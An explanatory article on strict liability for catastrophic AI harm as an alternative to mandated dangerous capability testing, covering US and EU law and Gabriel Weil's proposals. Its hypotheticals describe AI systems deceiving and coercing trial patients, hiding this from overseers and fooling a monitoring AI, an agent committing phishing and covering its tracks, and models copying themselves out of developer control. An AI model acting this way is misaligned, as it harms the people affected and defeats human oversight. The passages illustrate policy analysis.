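# Strict liability for catastrophic AI harm as an alternative to required dangerous capability testing

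## Liability rules, dangerous capability testing and the law as it stands

Strict liability for catastrophic AI harm is a proposal to make a company pay if its AI model causes mass death or damage, even if the company took reasonable care. The proposal belongs to tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongs other than breach of contract, such as car accidents, medical malpractice and faulty products. Some supporters offer it as an alternative to laws requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and some want both. Supporters mean it for frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable models. Neither US nor EU law imposes such liability today, though both already make developers pay for some harms.

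A hypothetical case helps show how the two kinds of law work. A developer releases a model, and someone of modest skill uses it to plan and carry out an attack on the computer systems of several hospitals, killing two hundred patients. The attacker has too little money to be worth suing. The patients are third parties who neither built nor bought the model, and the developer did not know the attacker existed.

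A testing law applies before release. If testers find that the model can do hacking tasks, the developer has to hold it back or add safeguards. If the tests miss the ability, the law does nothing to protect the patients. A liability law applies after the patients have died and makes the developer compensate their families. It can influence the release only if the developer expects, months earlier, that it would have to pay for harm like this.

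Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who wants strict liability for advanced AI, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that one advantage of a liability rule is that officials do not need to know which precautions make a model safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to work out which precautions are needed. A law that requires a particular test, by contrast, depends on someone having already found a test worth requiring.

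### What a dangerous capability test measures

A dangerous capability test measures whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. For the hospital case, a tester might set the model a series of break-ins on practice networks and count how many it completes without help. Making a weapon to test for weapons work would be irresponsible, so testers use substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory problems, or a trial in which novices attempt harmless lab procedures with and without the model. Testers often switch off the model's refusals first, because a determined attacker may find a way round them. Testers need a separate test to measure whether the refusals withstand attempts to get round them.

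If a model breaks into the practice network, the test has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that this tester could not get it to succeed with the instructions, tools and time used. Even a proven capability may not lead to harm, because the model may add little to what an attacker could already do with ordinary software, or the real hospital may have better defences than the practice network.

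Developers already run such tests voluntarily. A legal requirement removes the option of skipping them when a competitor is about to launch. It may also let outsiders choose the test tasks, give officials access to the results, or block release after a bad result, but a law can require testing without any of these provisions and leave the company to decide how to respond to the results.

### Negligence, strict liability and damages

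The economic reason for liability is external costs, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The developer and its customers agree on a price for the model without the hospital patients, so the price doesn't include the risk to them. Making the developer pay for the deaths gives it a financial reason to take that risk into account.

Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million. A safeguard costing $50 million would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $20 million. Because the safeguard would prevent $80 million of expected harm for $50 million, a court would probably find a developer negligent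 for leaving it out. A well-informed developer would install it under either rule, since it would otherwise face $100 million in expected damages.

Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining $20 million and the patients bear that risk, while under strict liability the developer bears it. Suppose the release would earn $60 million before any of these costs. The developer would come out $10 million ahead under negligence and $10 million behind under strict liability, so a company that looks only at profit would not release the model under strict liability.

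If users and the wider public would have gained more than $10 million in value beyond what the developer can charge for, strict liability has stopped a worthwhile release. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence partly because a court weighing reasonable care can consider benefits that the developer does not capture.

The calculation also depends on the developer knowing its own 1% risk and expecting to pay the full $10 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out the ideal conditions under which economists prove that liability produces the right amount of care: everyone is rational, uninsured and perfectly informed, markets have no other failures, and the courts work as they should. He then lists what breaks the result in practice, including firms too poor to pay, races for market share, over-optimistic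 managers and the hope of a government rescue. A developer that has never tested its model for hacking ability is far from perfectly informed, so the dispute over testing matters even to people who would rely on liability.

A defendant found liable owes compensatory damages, which cover the claimant's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. In the United States a claimant can get these only by showing malice or recklessness, and the due process clause limits their size relative to the compensatory award, as Weil explains in the AXRP interview. So even if strict liability applied to the hospital attack, a careful developer would owe compensation only for the two hundred deaths, however close the attack had come to killing two hundred thousand people.

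### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (House of Lords, 1868). A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through disused shafts under it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. He had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escaped. American courts extended the idea from land to activities, with blasting as the standard example. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) says that under the modern rule, people and companies are strictly liable for foreseeable harm from unusual activities that stay highly risky even when they take reasonable care.

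A judge, and not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies. The usual guide is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but need not. The second Restatement lists six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- whether the activity is a matter of common usage
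- whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it on
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The third Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage.

The hospital families could argue that reasonable care alone cannot remove the risk, and they could quote people in the field to support this. Weil told AXRP that even the leading labs do not yet know how to build safe systems. The developer would reply that the risk from any one model is small, and that nobody has shown otherwise.

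Common usage looks like the harder requirement, and much depends on how the judge describes the activity. Using a chatbot is very common, but only a few companies train frontier models. The small number of developers is of limited help to the families, because the commentary to the third Restatement treats electric wires and gas mains as common usage even though a single company may run them in any given town. They are in common usage because they are widespread in people's lives, and a developer whose model has millions of users would surely argue that the same is true of its model.

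The attacker's deliberate crime is a further difficulty. Under the second Restatement, a defendant remains strictly liable when a third person's innocent, careless or reckless conduct sets off the harm, but the list doesn't include deliberate crime. Some courts have imposed strict liability even then. In *Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site in Alaska to hide their theft, and the state's supreme court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage. That may be the nearest precedent for the hospital families, though judges already accept that explosives are dangerous and may not accept the same about an AI model.

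### Defective products

Another route is products liability, which makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with defects in their manufacture, design or accompanying information. Liability for manufacturing defects really is strict. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked and injures someone, the bottler pays for the injury however good its inspections were.

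Because copies of a model do not crack in this way, the families' complaint would concern the design: the model could plan an intrusion, and its safeguards were too weak to stop a criminal from using that ability. In many US states, a claimant proves a design defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. This is very close to the question in a negligence case, which is whether the company could have taken a precaution that was worth its cost. The claimant does not have to prove what the company's staff knew or how they behaved, but someone still has to show what a safer model would have looked like. That is difficult for hacking ability, because the skill of finding flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them.

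A "defect" test therefore brings back much of the fault inquiry, which makes strict products liability narrower than its name suggests. In the example above, a developer that had installed the $50 million safeguard could argue that its model had no defect. If a court agreed, the remaining $20 million of risk would stay with the patients, as it would under negligence.

American courts have also had to decide whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead. An essay in Lawfare argues that the scale on which AI can do harm justifies treating it as a product. Even if courts agree, products liability has a limited scope. Ramakrishnan includes among the problem areas open-source release, private access, a company's internal use of its own model and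 the storage of model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). If the hospital attacker had stolen the model from the developer's servers, the developer could fairly argue that it never sold anything.

### The law in the United States

Negligence is therefore the main liability rule in the United States for now. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains how American tort law applies when a developer's model causes large-scale harm or somebody uses it to do so. Ramakrishnan argues in a later article that, because so little regulation applies before release, general tort law will govern frontier AI development until legislatures do more.

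To win a negligence claim, the families would have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, perhaps by testing for hacking ability or waiting for better safeguards, and that this would have saved the patients. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) ties the standard of reasonable care for AI to expert knowledge of the potential risks, and dangerous capability tests are one way experts get that knowledge. The attacker's crime would not automatically relieve the developer of liability. Under the Restatement, a defendant is still liable for a stranger's crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's own conduct careless.

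Ramakrishnan wants courts to go a little further and adopt a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of what people may legitimately expect of it, a claimant could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would help claimants most where the model went wrong by itself. In the hospital case the model did what its user wanted, so the families would have to persuade the court that people may legitimately expect it to refuse.

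Weil thinks this leaves too much uncovered. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that current US law requires claimants to prove negligence and narrowly limits punitive damages. The two scholars disagree less about what the law is than about whether negligence is an adequate standard for risks this large.

Since 1 January 2026, under California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the change is narrow. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, point to the fault of others, and rely on having tested their system properly, and the law does not create strict liability. AB 316 would hardly matter in the hospital case, since the developer would blame the attacker and not the model,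 but it would matter a good deal if an AI agent had broken into the hospitals without anyone telling it to. Further liability bills are pending in Congress and the states.

### The law in the European Union

A broader EU rule will cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, and under the recitals providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the directive may cover a model that never goes on sale once the company puts it to commercial use in the Union. The directive does not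 cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Suppose the hospitals were in Rotterdam and the model came out in 2027. The families would have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend foreseeable use to some kinds of misuse, and give as examples a machine operator's loss of concentration and the behaviour of children. Using a model to attack a hospital is very different from either. A court could still find that the public expects a commercial model to resist such requests, but the wording does not settle the question. If the court found a defect, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because Article 13 rules out any reduction for the acts of third parties.

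The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. So if the law required developers to test for hacking ability and this developer had not done so, the families could argue that the court should presume a defect. It is uncertain whether a duty to test would count as such a requirement.

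The directive brings fault back most clearly through the development risk defence in Article 11. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. A developer that never looked for the defect cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered. But a testing law would miss a dangerous capability that no test of the day could reveal, and the directive may also excuse the developer in that case.

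Member states have some freedom to exclude this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out, so a family could recover damages for an unforeseeable danger in Finland but not in Germany.

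The directive also allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. The hospitals could not use it to claim for their wrecked equipment or lost income. It provides for compensation but not punitive damages. However, Article 15 forbids member states to limit what an injured person can recover under it, including through a national liability cap.

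Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some look certain to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from less than four months before the deadline, lists three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no visible progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has since published its act, on 27 October, with disclosure duties that apply to suppliers and market surveillance authorities as well as the defendant. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, claimants against a private company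 will generally have to rely on the old national rules for a while.

The UK Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report, so British law will stay as it is until at least then.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability and made claims easier to bring through disclosure rules and a presumption of causation, so reviving it would not introduce strict liability. Italy has adopted some similar measures on its own. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim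 against the liable party's insurer, as Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes.

The argument in Brussels has continued since the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation and the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive largely does not cover these stages because it applies to products on the market or in service.

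## The case for strict liability as the main safeguard

Gabriel Weil goes further than most supporters of strict liability because he would make it the main protection against catastrophic AI harm and use regulation to fill the gaps. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three authors who wanted regulation to lead and tort law to support it. Weil has kept to his position since. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he was to give in February describes liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

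### Costs that fall on strangers

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, starts from the external costs that developers impose on third parties. Weil points out that third parties, like the patients in the hospital case, lack the leverage of customers, who can switch to a competitor or demand compensation if they are harmed, so a developer has little commercial reason to spend money on third parties' safety.

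AXRP's interview gives an extreme example in which a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model that also has a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. Even if the company is worth a trillion dollars, the risk of losing it adds only $1 million to the expected cost. But US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of that is an expected loss to the world of $80 billion. The company would therefore take a bet that the world should refuse, even though nobody there has misjudged the odds.

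No court could award damages after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible, and he would use punitive damages for near misses to address those. Ordinary compensation covers the harms that a company could pay for, such as the hospital attack.

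Economists often recommend taxing external costs, but Weil, once an advocate of carbon taxes, thinks AI is a poor candidate for such a tax. A tax suits carbon because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage and officials can count the tonnes, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects the harm to be easier to trace and the risk harder to measure in advance. A tax on model size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Liability would cost the careless developer more, an effect he calls a "misalignment tax". Misalignment is the tendency of a model to pursue aims its makers did not intend.

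### What a regulator would have to know

To write a good safety rule, officials have to estimate the size of the risk, how far the rule would reduce it and what it would cost, and they lack the expertise that developers have. Weil expects even very capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thinks the obviously worthwhile rules add little, because a developer that expects to pay for harm would follow them anyway. He also thinks approval schemes give a company limited reason to keep improving safety once it has its approval, whereas a liability rule applies for as long as people use the model.

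Strict liability also requires less agreement about the risk than a testing rule does. Some researchers think advanced AI could soon kill everyone and others think this is fanciful, but a legislature has to settle on some view of the danger to set a testing rule. Under strict liability, what developers pay depends on the harm that actually happens, so they will pay very little if the sceptics are right. Weil concludes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine, that strict liability makes sense whatever the size of the risk.

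One weakness of strict liability is that a developer responds to the damages it expects, which depend on what its managers believe. A company whose managers think catastrophe is impossible will change nothing, however dangerous its model is. Weil called this a fair critique, and named Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as someone who does not really believe in extinction risk. His remedy is compulsory insurance, which would require the company to persuade a more cautious insurer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance is no substitute for liability, since insurance likely won't work without it. A required test has an advantage over liability alone here, because the sceptical company has to run it too.

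### Reasonable care and new safety research

Under negligence, a court has to decide what counts as reasonable care, which experts in the field are still working out. Strict liability removes that question, so Weil thinks courts would find it easier to apply. He adds that it would cause less trouble across US states than safety regulations would, because there would be no compliance standards to vary between states. Trials would still be hard, because the hospital families would have to prove causation and overcome the objection that a criminal did the harm.

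Courts also tend to judge care narrowly. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Weil says he expects them to ask whether some off-the-shelf technique would have prevented the injury. Suppose OpenAI does all the usual safety training and testing, but someone gets around the model's refusals and uses it to run a massive scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

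Anthropic proposed something close to this standard in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, who were debating a frontier AI bill called SB 1047. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to the outcome. The letter also described best practices in AI safety as a subject of original research, and Weil used that description to argue for strict liability. A developer could install the best available safeguards and still release a model that helps somebody shut down a city's power grid. It would be liable under Weil's proposal but not under Anthropic's.

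Some invented figures show how this affects spending on safety. A model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A standard test suite and the resulting fixes cost $20 million and cut the chance to 0.6%. New safety research costs another $20 million and cuts it further, to 0.3%. The courts treat the suite as reasonable care.

| What the developer buys | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Developer's total cost under negligence | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
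|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100M | up to $100M | $100M |
| Test suite | $20M | $60M | $20M | $80M |
| Test suite and research | $40M | $30M | $40M | $70M |

Under negligence, the developer buys only the suite, because that is enough to avoid liability and the research would add $20 million to its costs. Under strict liability, it also buys the research, which prevents $30 million of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $10 million.

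A negligence court could reach the same result by holding that reasonable care included the research, since it was worth its cost. But the claimant would have to name a precaution and show that it would have prevented the injury, which is close to impossible for a technique that nobody has invented. Strict liability does not require this proof. Weil makes a similar point about regulation, which is good at getting companies to adopt established practices and bad at getting them to look for new ones.

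The example favours strict liability in one respect, because the research saves a single developer more than it costs. If the research cost $40 million, the developer would turn it down, since it would save only $30 million in expected damages. But if five developers faced the same risk and could all use the results, the research would prevent $150 million of expected harm. Weil (2024) recognises this problem in *The limits of liability*. Safety research is a public good, meaning that one company's use of an idea leaves no less for the others and it is hard to keep them from using it. Markets supply too little of such goods, so he would add prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. Strict liability encourages more research than negligence does, though probably still less than society would want.

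### How much risk to take on

A company decides how much of a risky activity to do, as well as what precautions to take. Economists call that amount the activity level, and how negligence and strict liability treat it may be the most important difference between them. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. Under negligence, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a lighter car would have done. Under strict liability, the driver pays in any case, and so has a reason to consider both questions before setting out.

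For an AI developer, the equivalent questions are whether to build this kind of model at all and whether to release it now. Weil would like a company that is unsure about a model to wait six months until there are better tools for examining it.

To continue the example, suppose the developer has bought both the suite and the research, leaving $30 million of expected harm. Waiting six months for better safeguards would cost the developer $15 million in lost sales and cut the expected harm to $10 million. Under negligence, it has already met its duty, so waiting would cost it $15 million and save it nothing. Under strict liability, waiting would save it $20 million in expected damages, so it waits. It might also sell only to customers it has checked, if that reduced expected damages by more than it lost in sales.

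This part of the argument depends on a prediction about how judges will rule. Weil acknowledges that courts keep the inquiry narrow out of habit and that formal doctrine doesn't require it, so a court could find that releasing a particular model was itself careless. If courts often did so, negligence would come closer to strict liability.

Competition also complicates the example, because a developer that fears losing its whole market to a rival may value those six months at far more than $15 million. Strict liability would slow the rival too if the same law applied to both, but Weil acknowledges that winner-take-all races may distort decisions in ways that liability does not fully correct.

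### Benefits the developer does not capture

Critics usually object that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that, properly applied, it "would only discourage innovation when the risks exceed the expected benefits". As stated, this claim is too strong, because a developer weighs its expected damages against its own profit rather than the benefits to everyone.

In another invented case, a model for drug research would earn its developer $40 million and give the public $100 million in better health that the developer can't charge for. It would also carry $60 million of expected harm to third parties. Society would gain $80 million from its release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million, so it would not release the model.

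Weil accepts that AI development may have benefits of this kind, but proposes subsidising the development that produces them directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A grant of slightly more than $20 million would get the drug model released, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the risk because it would have to pay for any harm. Exempting developers from liability is also a subsidy, but he considers it poorly targeted. The exemption is worth $60 million to the drug developer in the example, but it would be worth $200 million to a company whose model carried $200 million of expected harm and had no public benefit.

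That is a good answer if the grants exist. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, though he allows that people can reasonably dispute how well it targets them. To set the right grant, officials would have to estimate a model's public benefits in advance. This looks about as hard as estimating its risks, which Weil does not trust regulators to do well. If a legislature passed strict liability without the subsidies, developers would not release some worthwhile models.

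The number would depend largely on how much it costs developers to reduce the risk. If a $10 million safeguard cut the expected harm from the drug model to $20 million, the developer would make $10 million after paying for the safeguard and the expected harm, and would release the model without a grant. Weil thinks the threat of liability mostly pushes companies to take such opportunities where they exist. He gives no figures for how common they are, but the objection isn't supported by better evidence.

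Weil addresses guns, a hard case for this reasoning. Nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, so manufacturers can do little to separate good uses from bad. Lawmakers can ban a weapon they think does more harm than good, and Weil sees no clear reason to prefer liability. He thinks AI is different because developers are working on safeguards against misuse. The difference may be small for hacking, which uses the same skill as repairing software.

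Ramakrishnan defends negligence on the ground that a court can take account of benefits the developer does not capture. But if Weil is right about the courts, a judge in a negligence case will not ask whether the project was worthwhile, and so will not weigh those benefits. Careful developers would be free to go ahead regardless of how much their models benefited the public.

### Other advocates and narrower versions

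Other organisations have called for strict liability as one measure among several. Mackenzie Arnold made the case to the US Senate in November 2023 for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, now the Institute for Law & AI. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also recommends it for harm caused by models that act on their own, for example by copying themselves out of the developer's control or pursuing goals that nobody gave them. The US government classes health care as critical infrastructure, so the hospital families could probably claim without proving fault.

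Arnold also wants legal duties to test models for capabilities people could misuse, to install safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and to monitor models after release. He would impose the heaviest duties before release where harms are hard to contain or repair afterwards. This is a reason not to rely on liability alone, because compensation helps least when the damage is irreversible.

He also argues that if developers were strictly liable when criminals used stolen models but not when they used published ones, a company could escape liability by publishing its model for anyone to download. He suggests that Congress might limit strict liability to the largest developers, or let companies apply for protection from it. He offers a duty to keep model weights secure as an alternative to strict liability here.

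In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes strict liability for developing general-purpose models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁵ computing operations, or models of equivalent capability. For models between that threshold and a lower one, such as 10²³, the law would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it proved otherwise. Under this presumption, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness, but a developer that could show it took reasonable care would still owe nothing, so it would have no extra reason to pay for new research or delay a release.

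The Future of Life Institute combines strict liability with strong regulation. Independent auditors would examine the most advanced models and could prohibit their release. A developer would also need a licence and have to show that its model was suitable for release. The institute and Arnold also both want joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to divide the cost. That would help where several firms contributed to the same system.

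Weil does not oppose safety rules as such. He asks that any law creating them include a savings clause stating that the rules do not replace liability, because judges sometimes read a regulatory scheme as replacing the right to sue.

Weil has also helped to design a much narrower form of strict liability, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. He gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent chooses phishing and identity theft as the easiest way to do this, and covers its tracks so that the user can't reasonably find out. Under the bill, the victims could hold the developer liable without showing that it was careless. They would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts require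 a state of mind, such as intent. For these, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer in a person who acted the same way, unless the developer rebutted this.

The bill would not help the hospital families, because the attacker intended the harm. Weil's full proposal treats training and deploying frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, so it could also cover misuse.

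### Harms and developers that liability does not reach

Weil concedes that strict liability has several limits, the most practical of which involves foreign developers. If one country imposes heavy liability, companies may move to another. They would still be liable for injuries in the first country, but Weil warns that a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with few assets there. A treaty under which countries enforced each other's judgments would help, though he doubts the United States and China would agree to one. He says most domestic AI regulation has the same weakness. A testing law may do slightly better, because officials can keep an untested product off the local market before it hurts anyone, but neither testing laws nor liability laws do much about a model that people can download from abroad.

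Liability is also less effective against governments. The law shields many of them from being sued, and their officials care more about political consequences than about damages paid from public funds. Weil expects that liability would do little to restrain leading AI laboratories if a state nationalised them, or government agencies that use private companies' models. He suggests these agencies may need a different safeguard, such as AI systems built to obey the law.

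A developer might be fully liable for harm that a hostile foreign state causes with a stolen model, yet be unable to prevent the theft. Weil accepts that some security rules, together with direct government help, may be warranted in this case. Liability could still discourage a company from building a dangerous model that it knows it cannot protect.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can cause harm directly through misuse or indirectly by intensifying competition between developers, and liability covers only the first. If Meta published a model and terrorists used an altered version to make a bioweapon, Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. Chinese laboratories might also learn from the model and catch up, OpenAI might rush its next release in response, and that release might injure someone. Meta would have added to the danger, but no court would hold it responsible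 for OpenAI's product. Weil suggests this may justify regulating open-weight releases directly.

Some harms give nobody grounds to sue. A false story that sways an election may damage a whole country without injuring any one person in a way that tort law recognises. Weil doubts that election interference and misinformation from AI are as serious as many people fear, but he agrees that other policies would have to deal with them.

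## Punitive damages for near misses

Compensatory damages give a developer no reason to reduce the part of a harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion. A 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm costs the company $1 billion in expected damages, and so does a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, because nobody can collect the other $900 billion. A safeguard that reduced the larger harm to $100 billion would lower the expected harm to the public by $9 billion without lowering the developer's expected damages.

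Weil calls such dangers uninsurable risks. The term covers extinction, disasters that leave no working courts, and disasters that bankrupt everyone responsible. In the AXRP interview, he puts a disaster that kills a million people in the last group. He thought insurance policies stop at around $10 billion, which would pay for roughly a thousand deaths at $10 million each. His paper, however, put the limit at $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that showed it could buy more coverage.

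Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happens, when a system causes a smaller, related harm. He calls such an incident a near miss or a warning shot, meaning that it could easily have been a catastrophe but the victims' losses are small enough to compensate. The developer would pay for those losses, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The Harvard College notice for his February 2026 talk still lists punitive damages for uninsurable risks as part of his framework.

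### The clinical trial

Weil explains the idea with an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky new drug. The system can't find enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, conceals this from its human overseers, and fools the more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients very ill, and they sue.

The people who deployed the system presumably thought it would do what they wanted, but they had no good reason to be sure that any failure would be this small. A system with more ambitious or longer-term goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

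In Weil's example, 100 patients lose $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would award that amount in punitive damages and divide it among the patients, giving each $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

A large punitive award would be a windfall for someone who lost $100,000, and might tempt people to seek out a minor injury from an AI system. Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses legislation that would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, according to its abstract. The developer would pay the same amount, so its incentives would not change.

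### Dividing by the chance of having to pay

Whether $2 billion is the right amount depends on how likely the near miss was. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Their rule sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of having to pay for it. *Deterrence and Damages*, a Michigan Law Review article, gives the example of a violation with a 25% chance of punishment, for which the penalty is four times the harm.

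The rule can't be applied directly to extinction because it would require dividing by the chance of having to pay, which is zero. Weil attaches the charge to a near miss instead, so the divisor becomes the chance that a near miss happens and leads to a successful lawsuit. In the illustrative figures below, the risk from the clinical trial stays at $2 billion, the patients always sue and win, and only the chance of the near miss varies.

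| Chance of the near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed | Per patient | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | $2B | $20M | 200 |
| 10% | 50 | $20B | $200M | 2,000 |
| 1% | 5 | $200B | $2B | 20,000 |

Before release, the developer in each row can expect to pay an average of $2 billion in damages. If the near miss had a 10% chance of happening and the court awarded only $2 billion, that average would fall to $200 million, a tenth of the risk the developer created.

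When near misses are rare, the scheme therefore has the same problem it was meant to solve, since few companies could pay $200 billion. Weil's Noema essay makes this point with a different calculation. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest award anyone can collect. If only ten happen, they can cover one just ten times as large. With a biggest collectable award of $10 billion and 50 near misses per catastrophe, the scheme could cover a loss of $500 billion, half the loss in his example.

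Weil's formula, which he sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves some doubt about whether it makes this adjustment. One claimant's punitive damages, *S*, are

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

where:

- *N* is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk
- *CP* is the claimant's compensation
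- *CT* is the total compensable harm
- *EP* measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the uninsurable risk
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms

This paragraph treats the last fraction as one. Weil first defines *CT* as the total compensable harm *expected* from the developer's conduct. If the $10 million near miss had a 10% chance of happening and the system could do no other compensable harm, *CT* is $1 million. Each patient's $100,000 is a tenth of *CT*, so each receives $200 million and the total is $20 billion, as the Polinsky and Shavell rule requires.

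Later in the post, however, Weil says that estimating this quantity only requires working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, *CT* is $10 million, each patient receives $20 million, and the total is $2 billion no matter how unlikely the near miss was. The clinical trial figures match this version. The two versions agree only if the near miss was certain to happen. Weil told AXRP that his scheme needs a high probability of at least one near miss before the catastrophe.

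He says he wants developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. When near misses are uncertain, only the first definition achieves this, but under that definition the jury must also estimate another difficult probability.

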